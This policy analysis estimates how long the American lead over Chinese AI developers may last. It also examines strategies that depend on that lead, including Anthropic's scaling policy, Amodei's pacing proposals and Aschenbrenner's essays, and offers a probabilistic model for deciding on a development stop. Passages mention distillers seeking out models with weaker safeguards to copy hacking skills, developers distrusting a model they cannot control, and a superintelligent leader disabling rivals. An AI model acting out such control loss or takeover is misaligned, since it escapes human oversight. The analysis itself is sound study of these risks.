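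Hiroshima showed once that an atomic bomb could work, but every new American model shows Chinese companies something else worth trying. AI Under Heaven estimates that Chinese equivalents follow four to six months later. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models because he thought copying Claude would let them keep closing the gap but hardly ever get ahead. Lambert disagrees that copying has this limit, noting that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was for a time better than the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well.

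### A bomb test and a moving frontier

The American lead in testing an atomic bomb ended when the Soviet Union tested one. In AI, a follower can keep reaching levels of capability that the leader reached earlier without ever catching up. This has been the pattern since 2023, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind in Epoch AI's scores.

A simple calculation shows how long this could last. The best American score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a lag of seven months corresponds to about 8.2 points. If Chinese models also improve by 14 points a year, the lag stays at seven months indefinitely. If they improve 10 percent faster, they gain 1.4 points a year:

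time to catch up = 8.2 ÷ (15.4 − 14) ≈ 6 years

Neither country's progress is this steady, but the example shows why a follower can improve faster than the leader and still take years to catch up. It also shows why a permanent lag gives the leader only limited protection. If China stays seven months behind, it will still have every capability that worries American planners, seven months after the United States does.

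Nuclear weapons, like AI, involved a continuing competition, so the two technologies differ less than they seem to. The American lead grew with the size of the stockpile, from about five years at 100 warheads to about seven at 1,000. A planner concerned with stockpile size therefore faced a race much like today's in AI. AI can also present the kind of problem the CIA had in 1949, when it was waiting for the first Soviet test. Someone watching for a Chinese model that can break into Chrome is also waiting for a single event.

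### Easier to measure, harder to keep

An AI lead is easier to measure than a nuclear lead was, mainly because Chinese companies publish their models. The CIA could not see what the Soviets had produced, so it tried to estimate this from their uranium and repeated the same mistake for years. American testers who misjudge China's supply of chips can still download its latest model and test it, so they will usually discover a serious error within months.

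The inputs used to train the models are less visible. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted chips, but he offered no evidence, and Moonshot did not answer questions about how it had trained the model. A forecast of next year's lag depends on this kind of information.

The number of companies makes an AI lead harder to keep. In the 1940s the United States had to watch one rival state. Today the lead in a capability ends when the fastest of several Chinese companies reaches it. Suppose that each of the six companies named by the American agencies has a 20 percent chance of doing so by a certain date. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is:

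1 − 0.8^6 ≈ 74%

The true figure would be lower, because the companies face the same chip shortage and often copy the same models. But it would still be well above the 20 percent that someone watching a single company would expect.

Having many American companies also makes the lead easier to lose, because a distiller can target the least protected one. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and one from another American company, which it thought had weaker safeguards. Reuters' sources say that when OpenAI and Anthropic improved their defences, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta. Anthropic may also lose 5 to 7 percent of its revenue because of its strong defences, which gives its competitors a reason not to adopt similar ones.

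The same competition helps the United States by pushing its companies to improve quickly, as they did in the two months after Kimi K3 came out. But each model they release gives Chinese companies something else to copy.

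## Which AI strategies depend on a lead, and how long a lead do they need?

Several well-known AI strategies depend on the United States staying ahead of China, but few include a figure for how long the lead must be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was the most specific, wanted about two years. Testers measured a lead of four to seven months in the summer and autumn of 2026.

The strategies also differ in whether a country uses its lead to do safety work, to bargain, or to get so far ahead that no rival can catch up. These purposes conflict, because every month used for safety work shortens the lead that remains for the other two.

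### A lead to spend on safety

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve one another until they are far more capable than people. He thought developers might need to delay for about six months in the middle of it to make sure they could still control their systems. A country with a lead of, say, two years could use part of it for this delay. If the lead were only two months, he expected both countries to race ahead with no margin for safety.

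A six-month delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead. If China kept up its pace, the same delay today would leave the United States between one month ahead and two months behind.

A two-year lead was already an optimistic assumption in 2024. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner mentions Yi-Large, a Chinese model that seemed to match OpenAI's GPT-4 a little over a year after that model's release. He expected American companies to stay well ahead through better methods, but only if they stopped China from stealing them, so his remedy for a shrinking lead was much tighter security at the companies.

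*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes an ending in which the United States successfully slows its AI development with a lead of about two months. The leading American company stops relying on a model it distrusts and builds safer ones, while the president takes computing power from other American companies and gives it to the leader. AI research in the scenario is already moving many times faster than normal, so a two-month lead is a larger gap in capability than it would be today. The slowdown also works largely because the American side has far more chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not present this ending as a recommendation.

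### When would Anthropic pause?

Anthropic has published one of the few formal commitments that depend on a lead. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and journalists reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

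As reported, Anthropic dropped its general commitment, but it also made two narrower promises to delay. The first, in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and release until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead", which it does not define in months.

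The bar for "highly capable" is also high. In February, Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

The second promise does not require a lead. If every competitor with such models can argue strongly that they are safe, Anthropic will match them, and will delay if necessary. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic would go ahead anyway if it tried to match them and failed. His objection seems to confuse this promise with a weaker one, under which Anthropic would try to copy a single competitor's better safeguard but would not necessarily delay.

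In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company would "strongly consider" doing so, but does not promise to.

The policy refers to Anthropic's lead over all other companies, including American ones. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI and Google were the first to pass the levels that the leading Chinese models reached in 2026. So Anthropic could be half a year ahead of China and still have no lead that would oblige it to wait. Because the policy requires "clear evidence", any serious doubt about the lead also releases Anthropic from its promise.

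Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that the older policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards than before and promises stronger ones only if it is clearly ahead or other developers do the same.

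Many readers had missed the escape clause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this impression. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the old text read as an unconditional policy, which made the change "massive". The escape clause supports Karnofsky's account of what Anthropic had technically promised, but the commenter is right that the company had let people believe the policy was unconditional.

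Williams and Freund worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had always doubted that it would pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep.

### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the whole industry slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He proposed first letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

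Amodei was not claiming that the United States had a lead of a year or two. He meant a delay in reaching dangerous capabilities. If China slowed down by the same amount, the delay would cost no lead at all. If only the United States slowed down and China kept to its own schedule, the United States would still get there first only if:

delay < American lead in the dangerous capability

With a lead of four to seven months, a one-year delay would put China five to eight months ahead, and a two-year delay would put it 17 to 20 months ahead. The present lead is therefore too short to provide the time Amodei wants. He would need a Chinese slowdown, a longer lead, or both.

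According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei acknowledges that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he does not want any slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports tighter limits on chips, model theft and distillation.

In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposed legal speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

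### A lead to bargain with

Aschenbrenner also wanted to use the lead to reach an agreement with China, but only once it was clear the United States would win decisively. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He thought an earlier treaty would be unstable because each side would be tempted to break it, and would fear the other doing so first, if a lead of a few months could be decisive.

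Amodei had outlined a similar bargain in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use the lead to become militarily superior and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped its adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same terms. He did not say how many months' lead the coalition would need.

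For this purpose, China has to believe that it can never catch up, and convincing it of that is harder than measuring the lead. Chinese companies have been months behind since 2023, so another gap of that size gives them little reason to believe it. Even a complete monopoly may not be enough, since the United States was the only country with the bomb until the Soviet test in 1949, and the Baruch Plan had still produced no agreement by then.

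A larger lead could also make an agreement less likely. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes China's state-run Global Times calling the September proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". Aschenbrenner favoured offering a deal partly because he expected that a losing side might try to sabotage the winner's data centres.

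### A lead to win outright

Some American policy has aimed at a permanent lead over China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration limited China's access to chips partly out of a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human intellectual work) would become permanently dominant.

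Aschenbrenner compared a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He put that advantage at 20 to 30 years of military technology. The comparison works only if AI greatly speeds up military research, and he imagined a century of progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of four to seven months would be worth about three to six years of ordinary progress, far less than the coalition had. He also thought a few months might be decisive if the intelligence explosion was fast enough, so the lead he required depends heavily on a speed nobody has observed.

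A country that wants to win outright may lose a lot from any slowdown. A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, describes the argument that a bigger lead could bring disproportionate rewards. In its hypothetical example, AI that is 5 percent better than a rival's gives a country an extra 5 percent of the world economy, while AI that is 10 percent better gives it 20 percent. A country whose lead fell from 10 percent to 5 would lose three-quarters of the reward. Bauschard doubts that a small advantage in models would produce military dominance, since manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

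### The official lead, and the case against slowing down

American officials rarely state the US lead in months. In June 2026, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, put it at six to nine months. His estimate overlaps with the measured range but extends two months beyond it. Kumari reports that when Trump rejected a slowdown in September, he said the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

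The table compares the lead each strategy would need with the measured lead of four to seven months. The entry for Amodei's proposal assumes that only the United States slows down.

| Strategy | Main use of the lead | Lead needed | Multiple of the measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Safety work, then a deal with China | about 2 years | 3.4 to 6 |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | A deal backed by military superiority | a clear advantage; no number | unknown |
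| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Safety work | about 2 months, with far more chips | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Safety work | "significant", over all competitors | unknown |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Safety work | more than 1 to 2 years | more than 1.7 to 6 |

On these figures, the lead is too short for the two strategies that need a year or more. Anyone who believes China will keep up its pace whatever America does can reasonably conclude that a long slowdown would end America's lead.

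### Does China slow down when America does?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US in AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely. Following includes distillation, cheaper training data, and using methods that American companies have already shown to work. If this is right, following removes about half of the lead the US would otherwise have, and Chinese companies would have less to follow if American companies slowed down.

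The effect depends on how American companies slow down. If they keep building but wait six more months before releasing each model, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from six months later, so the gap between the two sides' finished models might stay the same or even grow. But the American companies would still be developing dangerous capabilities internally, so the delay would not provide the extra time that Amodei wants.

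The companies could instead limit their computing power or their use of AI to do AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a substantial part of the lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each step took ten times as much, a company that gave up half its chips would lose only about 0.3 of a step.

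It would be risky to assume that a lead of 13 or 14 months allows a slowdown of that length. During an American slowdown, Chinese companies could keep learning from models that are already public and doing their own research. Even the full 14 months would not cover a two-year delay.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, and that the number of months is the wrong measure. As AI improves, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. He therefore thinks the United States has room to slow down.

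Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If four American companies shared the American total equally, each would have only a little over twice as much as a single Chinese project. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by having the president combine the American companies' chips.

Others think policy can preserve or lengthen the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial advantage in computing power and mostly need "to avoid squandering" it. Before DeepSeek released R1, Amodei (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration to use export controls to establish a "historic advantage". After the release, he wrote that the controls were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago" (quoted in ChinaTalk). A shorter lead made him want to lengthen it, just as it had made Aschenbrenner's case for better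 security more urgent.

Some safety measures need hardly any lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes American bills that would make the largest companies publish the rules their models are supposed to follow. A company can do that without delaying a model by months, so the bills don't depend on whether the lead is four months or nine.

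## How should a strategy allow for being wrong about its lead?

Planners whose strategy depends on a lead should assign probabilities to a range of possible lengths for that lead, and work out in advance what they would lose if the follower arrived early. Past races can't supply those probabilities directly, but they show that leaders have both overestimated and underestimated their leads. Some rivals arrived years before anyone expected them, and others were far behind where the leader feared they were.

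### How long have leads lasted?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, collected six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union and estimated the gap in each:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
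| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies, which is too wide a range to plan on. The geometric mean of the six gaps is about 11 months, and a typical gap is longer or shorter than that by a factor of about five.

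Two of the gaps also depend heavily on which milestone is counted. Bostrom dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, which would give a gap of nine months, so his 36 months must be measured to the two-stage bomb of 1955. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile first, in 1957, so the four-month American lead must be based on a later milestone.

The table leaves out races that the follower never finished. For example, the Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon, so the American lead has no length to record. Omitting such cases makes leads look shorter than they are. The table also can't be used to work out how often leads surprise people, because it doesn't include forecasts of how long each lead would last.

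### Rivals who were slower than feared

The Manhattan Project began partly as a race against a German bomb, and the fear of one was reasonable at first. According to Ord, German officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939 and started a secret project in the war office immediately afterwards. Germany also gave its project moderate political support that year, well before the United States committed itself fully. But the German project stalled. The American intelligence effort against Germany, which Houghton calls "immensely successful" in a passage quoted in the Texas National Security Review roundtable, had found this out by 1944, but the Americans kept building the bomb.

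In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. By 1961, American officials knew that the United States was ahead.

China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, is a more complicated case. Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced on 29 September that it might happen soon. But *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr 2014) shows that on 26 August the intelligence agencies had still thought a test more likely after the end of the year. Earlier forecasts had erred the other way. In December 1960 the CIA predicted that China could test a device during 1963, and according to a document at the National Security Archive, Air Force analysts suggested late 1961, almost three years too early.

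The August 1964 estimate of when China would test a bomb went wrong in much the same way as the estimates of the Soviet bomb. Satellite photographs showed that the Chinese would have a test site ready by about October. But the analysts knew of only one Chinese reactor that could make plutonium for a bomb, and they thought it had started in early 1964, too late to supply a bomb before mid-1965. They relied on this supposed shortage of material rather than the photographs, as their predecessors had relied on a supposed shortage of Soviet uranium.

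This time the CIA revised its estimate just before the test. *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Chamberlain, 1964), a CIA memorandum of 15 October, withdrew the August judgment. A second look at the reactor site had shown that it had enough electric power to run by March 1963. Chamberlain, who headed the agency's scientific intelligence, now thought a test could come at any time, and it came the next day. The device used enriched uranium from a plant he had dismissed as only partly complete, so the CIA was right about the timing but wrong about the material.

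### Which forecasts do people remember?

People remember the 1949 forecasts because they failed. When a lead lasts longer than expected, there is no event to report, so famous cases overrepresent leads that ended early.

Suppose forecasters estimate how long 100 leads will last and typically miss by a factor of two, guessing too long as often as too short. About 16 leads will last less than half as long as expected, and about 16 will last more than twice as long. A historian who studied only the leads that ended surprisingly early would conclude that leaders always overestimate their leads, although these forecasters had no such bias.

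In Good Authority, the political scientist Alex Bollfrass makes this complaint about the study of intelligence, which he says concentrates on large, unrepresentative failures such as Pearl Harbor. He compared Cold War estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with what those countries were doing, and found that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates how well analysts could predict dates, since judging correctly that a country has no bomb is much easier than predicting when it will get one.

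Bollfrass found that when analysts since the 1960s did make mistakes, they underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they overestimated it. Another political scientist, Alexander Montgomery-Amo, found nearly the opposite. Koch's magazine profile *Weapons grade* reports Montgomery-Amo's view that American intelligence had overestimated nuclear threats for decades.

They could both be right if they counted different mistakes. Analysts overestimate a threat when they predict a bomb a country never builds, but they can still be slow to notice progress in a country determined to build one. China's AI companies are plainly trying to catch up, so Bollfrass's pattern is the more relevant warning for anyone relying on an American lead in AI.

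### A lead with a probability attached

The following example is not a forecast of the actual American lead. Let *L* be the remaining lead in months, and suppose its median is seven, the average by which Epoch AI finds Chinese models have trailed since 2023. Suppose the leader then stops completely for *s* months while the follower continues at its own pace. The leader is still ahead when the stop ends if *L* is greater than *s*.

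To calculate the chance of that, we need a distribution for *L*. A lognormal distribution is a natural choice because it never gives a negative lead and because it treats errors as multiples, so that *L* is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. AI forecasters already use it for other uncertain quantities, as in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. If *k* is the typical error, expressed as a factor, then:

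P(*L* > *s*) = Φ(ln(7 ÷ *s*) ÷ ln *k*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a normal bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For a six-month stop and a typical error of a factor of two, ln(7 ÷ 6) is 0.154 and ln 2 is 0.693. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.222, and Φ(0.222) is about 59 percent. The table gives the results for four lengths of stop:

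| Length of full stop | Chance of staying within the lead, typical error a factor of 2 | Same, typical error a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 89% | about 100% |
| 6 months | 59% | 76% |
| 9 months | 36% | 13% |
| 12 months | 22% | 1% |

More uncertainty about the lead makes short stops riskier and long stops safer. With a typical error of a factor of two, the true lead falls between 3.5 and 14 months about two-thirds of the time. A lead near the low end would endanger a three-month or six-month stop that otherwise looks safe. A 12-month stop would have some chance if the lead were near the high end, but it would still probably fail overall.

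A stop of seven months, the median lead, has only an even chance of staying within the actual lead. A cautious planner who wants a 90 percent chance could stop for 5.3 months if the typical error in estimating the lead is a factor of 1.25, but for only 2.9 months if it is a factor of two.

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 countries to judge how likely various statements were to be true. Statements that the officials called 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. If forecasters' 90 percent ranges for how long a lead will last were also right only 57 percent of the time, the ranges would need to be about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who thought his typical error was a factor of 1.4 should then assume a factor of two.

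Friedman measured quick answers to a survey, and officials may do better when they have months to write an estimate. He cites one analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Two minutes of training made the officials in his survey noticeably less overconfident.

Analysts who measure a lead correctly can still misjudge how long it will last, because a lucky discovery could shorten it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states whose technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so the one that starts behind may catch up with or overtake the other.

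### What if the leader restarts slowly, or the follower slows down too?

The table assumes that the leader can resume at full speed on the day the stop ends, and that the follower gains a full month for every month of the stop. Neither is certain. Let *r* be the number of months the leader needs to restart, and *g* the number of months the follower gains for each month that the leader loses. The stop then uses up this much of the lead:

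lead used = *g* × (*s* + *r*)

If engineers have left and companies have let other customers use their chips, restarting might take two months. A six-month stop would then use eight months of lead, and its chance of staying within the lead would fall from 59 percent to 42 percent.

A follower that relies on the leader's outputs would also slow down during the stop. If it gained only half a month per month, a six-month stop with an immediate restart would use three months of lead, and the lead would be long enough 89 percent of the time. With both changes, the stop would use four months, and the lead would be enough 79 percent of the time.

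For a six-month stop, these assumptions affect the chance of success more than the precision of the estimate does. Changing the typical error moves that chance between 59 and 76 percent, while changing *r* and *g* moves it between 42 and 89 percent. A government considering a stop might therefore learn more by studying how much Chinese companies depend on American models than by measuring the present lag more precisely.

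The assumption of half a month is also the one most likely to be wrong. Bostrom compares imitation to cycling into a headwind, which slows the leader while the riders behind are sheltered. But followers can keep going when the leader stops. Chinese companies could find ways to improve other than imitation, and during a long stop they might have to.

### When is a stop worth the risk?

A stop can be worth making even if it might outlast the lead. Let *B* be the benefit of the stop and *C* the loss if the follower arrives before it ends. The leader should stop for *s* months if:

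*B* > *C* × P(*L* ≤ *s*)

The benefit of stopping and the harm from losing the lead have to be in the same units, such as percentage points of risk of a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that six months of safety work would lower that risk by five points, and that losing the lead would do as much harm as raising the risk by ten points. If estimates of the lead are typically off by a factor of two, the chance that it ends within six months is 41 percent. The expected loss is then 4.1 points, less than the benefit, so the leader should stop. If restarting took two months, the expected loss would rise to 5.8 points and the leader should not stop.

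Few people would trust anyone's figures for *B* and *C*, but the rule also shows how large the loss would have to be, compared with the benefit, to rule out a stop:

| Length of full stop | Chance that the lead ends first | Stop unless the loss is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11% | 9 times the benefit |
| 6 months | 41% | 2.4 times the benefit |
| 9 months | 64% | 1.6 times the benefit |
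| 12 months | 78% | 1.3 times the benefit |

Longer stops should bring larger benefits, so *B* is not the same in every row. How fast *B* grows depends on how quickly safety work progresses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the choice to that of a heart patient weighing a risky operation against the growing risk of waiting. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises his finding that the best delay is usually months or a few years. Only a moderate rate of progress justifies a longer delay, because a short one captures most of the benefit when safety work goes very fast, and waiting gains little when it goes very slowly.

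The rule counts the same loss whether the follower arrives a day or six months before the stop ends. A leader that discovered it had fallen a day behind could probably recover, so the rule overstates the loss from stops that barely outlast the lead and understates the loss from those that far outlast it.

### Turning the rule into a plan

A planner first has to specify which capability the lead is in, because a lead can be months longer in one skill than in another. Someone planning a slowdown should ask when China would reach the level at which the American companies intend to stop, because the slowdown would use up only the lead at that level.

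The planner should then forecast the remaining lead, write down the date of the forecast, and recalculate as time passes. The result can be surprising. Suppose the median is seven months, the typical error is a factor of two, and the leader keeps checking whether the follower has arrived:

| Time since the forecast, with no sign of the follower | New median for the remaining lead, typical error a factor of 2 |
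|---|---|
| 0 months | 7.0 months |
| 3 months | 4.7 months |
| 7 months | 4.2 months |
| 12 months | 4.4 months |

The remaining lead stops shrinking because the longer the follower takes, the more likely it is that the original forecast was too short. So a forecaster who says "four or five more months" all year isn't necessarily being careless. Gordin describes Americans who kept saying that the Soviet bomb was five years away, and in principle they could have been reasoning this way. But this reasoning works only for forecasters who admit great uncertainty. If forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.25, the remaining lead after seven months would be little more than one month. Anyone who keeps postponing the date should therefore plan for a wide range of dates, including early ones.

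A forecast should also give weight to contrary evidence. In the August 1964 estimate of the Chinese bomb, analysts noted that it would be odd for China to prepare a test site without having a device to test, but they explained this away by supposing that work at such a remote place would take a long time. If they had instead given a 70 percent chance that China was short of plutonium and a 30 percent chance that it had a source they had missed, they would have had to tell policymakers that a test that autumn was a serious possibility. Friedman likewise recommends that analysts always consider several hypotheses, because the officials he surveyed were especially prone to believe false statements.

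A government could easily check for that tendency by asking one group of analysts how likely the American lead is to last beyond June, and another how likely China is to catch up by June. The two answers should add up to 100 percent. If they add up to 130, both groups have probably been too ready to agree with the statement they were given.

Next, the plan needs triggers, which are observations that the leader agrees in advance will make it end, shorten or review the stop. A trigger has to come early enough to leave time to restart. If restarting takes two months, a leader that waits for China to match its best model will restart two months too late. It could instead act when a Chinese model reaches the level American models had reached two or three months before the stop began. False alarms are likely, as the Air Force found with its 111 alerts before the Soviet test, so the plan should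 also include a second check to confirm each trigger.

Tests of finished models probably make better triggers than counts of chips. Good Authority reports Bollfrass's finding that intelligence agencies did worse at assessing nuclear programmes that relied on imports, even though trade would be expected to leave a trail. Counts of Chinese companies' imported and rented chips may be unreliable too. But a trigger based on tests would fail if a company stopped publishing its models.

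A long stop can also be split into stages. In the example, a three-month stop has an 89 percent chance of staying within the lead. If the follower has not caught up by then, the lead has a 66 percent chance of lasting another three months. The leader can then use three months of new evidence to decide whether more safety work is worth the risk.

### Work that keeps its value

The planner should prefer work that is still useful if the lead ends early. A six-month stop has only a 59 percent chance of ending before the lead does, but it provides an average of 5.1 months of work before the stop or the lead ends. A 12-month stop provides an average of 7.4 months. If each month of work brings some benefit, as work on better tests or security against theft might, the leader keeps most of the benefit even when the follower catches up early. If everything depends on a result at the end, such as a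 new kind of model that is safe only once it is finished, nearly all of the work could be wasted if the follower catches up early. The most useful and most certain work should therefore come first.

Some preparations have almost no downside, whether or not the forecast is right. Rusk's announcement in September 1964 was one. According to Burr, the State Department wanted to limit the effect of a Chinese test on world opinion, and Rusk spoke while most intelligence analysts still thought a test was months away. If they had been right, he would have lost little. After the test there was "no panic" in East Asia except in Taiwan, possibly in part because the Americans had prepared the region.

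A lead that the United States is saving as a bargaining chip may lose most of its value on the day China catches up. A government that wants to trade its lead for something should not wait until the last month it expects to be ahead, because China could catch up sooner.

### Stopping together

The planner should compare stopping alone with an agreement under which the rival stops too. An agreement is attractive mainly for long stops. In the example, a leader that stops alone for 12 months has a 78 percent chance of losing its lead. Suppose the rival promises to stop as well, but there is a 30 percent chance that it will secretly carry on from the first day. If nobody notices the cheating, the leader's chance of losing its lead is 0.3 × 78 percent, or about 23 percent. If inspectors discover the cheating after three months and the leader takes two more months to restart, the cheating uses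 up only five months of the lead, and the chance of losing it falls to about 9 percent.

For a three-month stop, the agreement lowers the risk only from 11 percent to about 3 percent, which may not be worth the months it would take to negotiate. These figures assume a 30 percent chance of cheating, which is no easier to estimate than the lead. They still show the value of inspection, which doesn't have to be perfect to help. Good Authority reports that Western intelligence agencies assessed nuclear programmes more accurately when the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected them more strictly. Even inspectors who only checked the accounts at declared sites made it much harder to hide secret work.

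### Where does the typical error come from?

The model's most obvious weakness is that nobody knows the typical error. We can't estimate it from two famous surprises, and Ord warns that the atomic bomb should be read as another traveller's account of a nearby land, not as a map. The CIA's forecast of July 1948 overstated how much longer the atomic monopoly would last by a factor of more than four. If a factor of two were typical, an overestimate that large would happen only about 2 percent of the time. Either the CIA made an unusually bad forecast, or a factor of two is too small. We can't tell which from one error, and the first explanation is quite plausible because historians tend to choose interesting cases.

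Forecasters can also improve. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates. Miller found that the judgments were quite overconfident at first but got better over time.

If a lead is estimated at seven months, a three-month stop will probably fit within it and a 12-month stop probably won't, whether the typical error is a factor of 1.25 or two. A seven-month stop has an even chance either way. The size of the error matters most for stops of about five or ten months, where going from one factor to the other changes the chance of staying within the lead by about 25 percentage points. For the six-month safety delay that Aschenbrenner proposed, the change is 17 points.

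### The cost of overrating a rival

A planner could try to be safe by assuming the rival is closer than the evidence suggests. In *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's retrospective on its analysis of the Soviet Union, a contributor recalls that Cold War intelligence analysts leaned toward the most plausible worst case. They believed that underestimating the threat could bring defeat, while overestimating it would only mean paying for too much insurance. They rarely considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones.

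The same reaction is possible in AI. If the United States speeds up because it overrates China, China may speed up too, and both will have less time for safety work. Exaggerating the threat can also tempt the leading country to attack its rival. In 1963, President Kennedy was so worried about a Chinese bomb that officials started planning possible strikes on China's nuclear sites. They dropped the idea before China tested a bomb, after a State Department study argued that the new threat did not justify the risks of an attack.

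In the model, exaggerating the rival's progress means lowering the median lead. If a planner halved it to 3.5 months as a precaution, the estimated chance that a three-month stop would stay within the lead would fall from 89 percent to 59, and the planner might reject a stop that was well worth making. It is better to keep the best estimate as the median and widen the range around it, which allows for a rival that is either slower or faster than expected.

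### How bad is it to lose the lead?

People who agree on how long the lead is can still disagree about whether to stop, because they disagree about *C*. American officials had the same dispute about China in the early 1960s. A Pentagon office warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might put 100 million American lives at risk. Analysts at RAND and in the State Department expected a nuclear-armed China to remain cautious. When China tested its bomb, a State Department paper concluded that the test would not change the real military balance in East Asia.

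For AI, the loss depends largely on how fast the technology is advancing when the follower catches up. Bostrom imagines a project that takes nine months to go from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the leader reaches superintelligence three months before the rival's system can take over its own improvement. Bostrom thinks the leader could then disable its competitors. If the leader stopped for nine months, the rival would be three months ahead and would have the same opportunity.

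If AI improves much more slowly than that, a rival that gets ahead by three months might gain some customers and a temporary military advantage, but the former leader could catch up. A person who expects fast progress may reject even a three-month stop because he thinks losing the lead would be far more than nine times as bad as the safety work would be good. But he also has reason to value the safety work more, since a mistake in a system that improves so quickly would be hard to correct. Raising *C* and *B* by the same factor leaves the decision unchanged, so the speed of AI progress is not by itself an argument against stopping.
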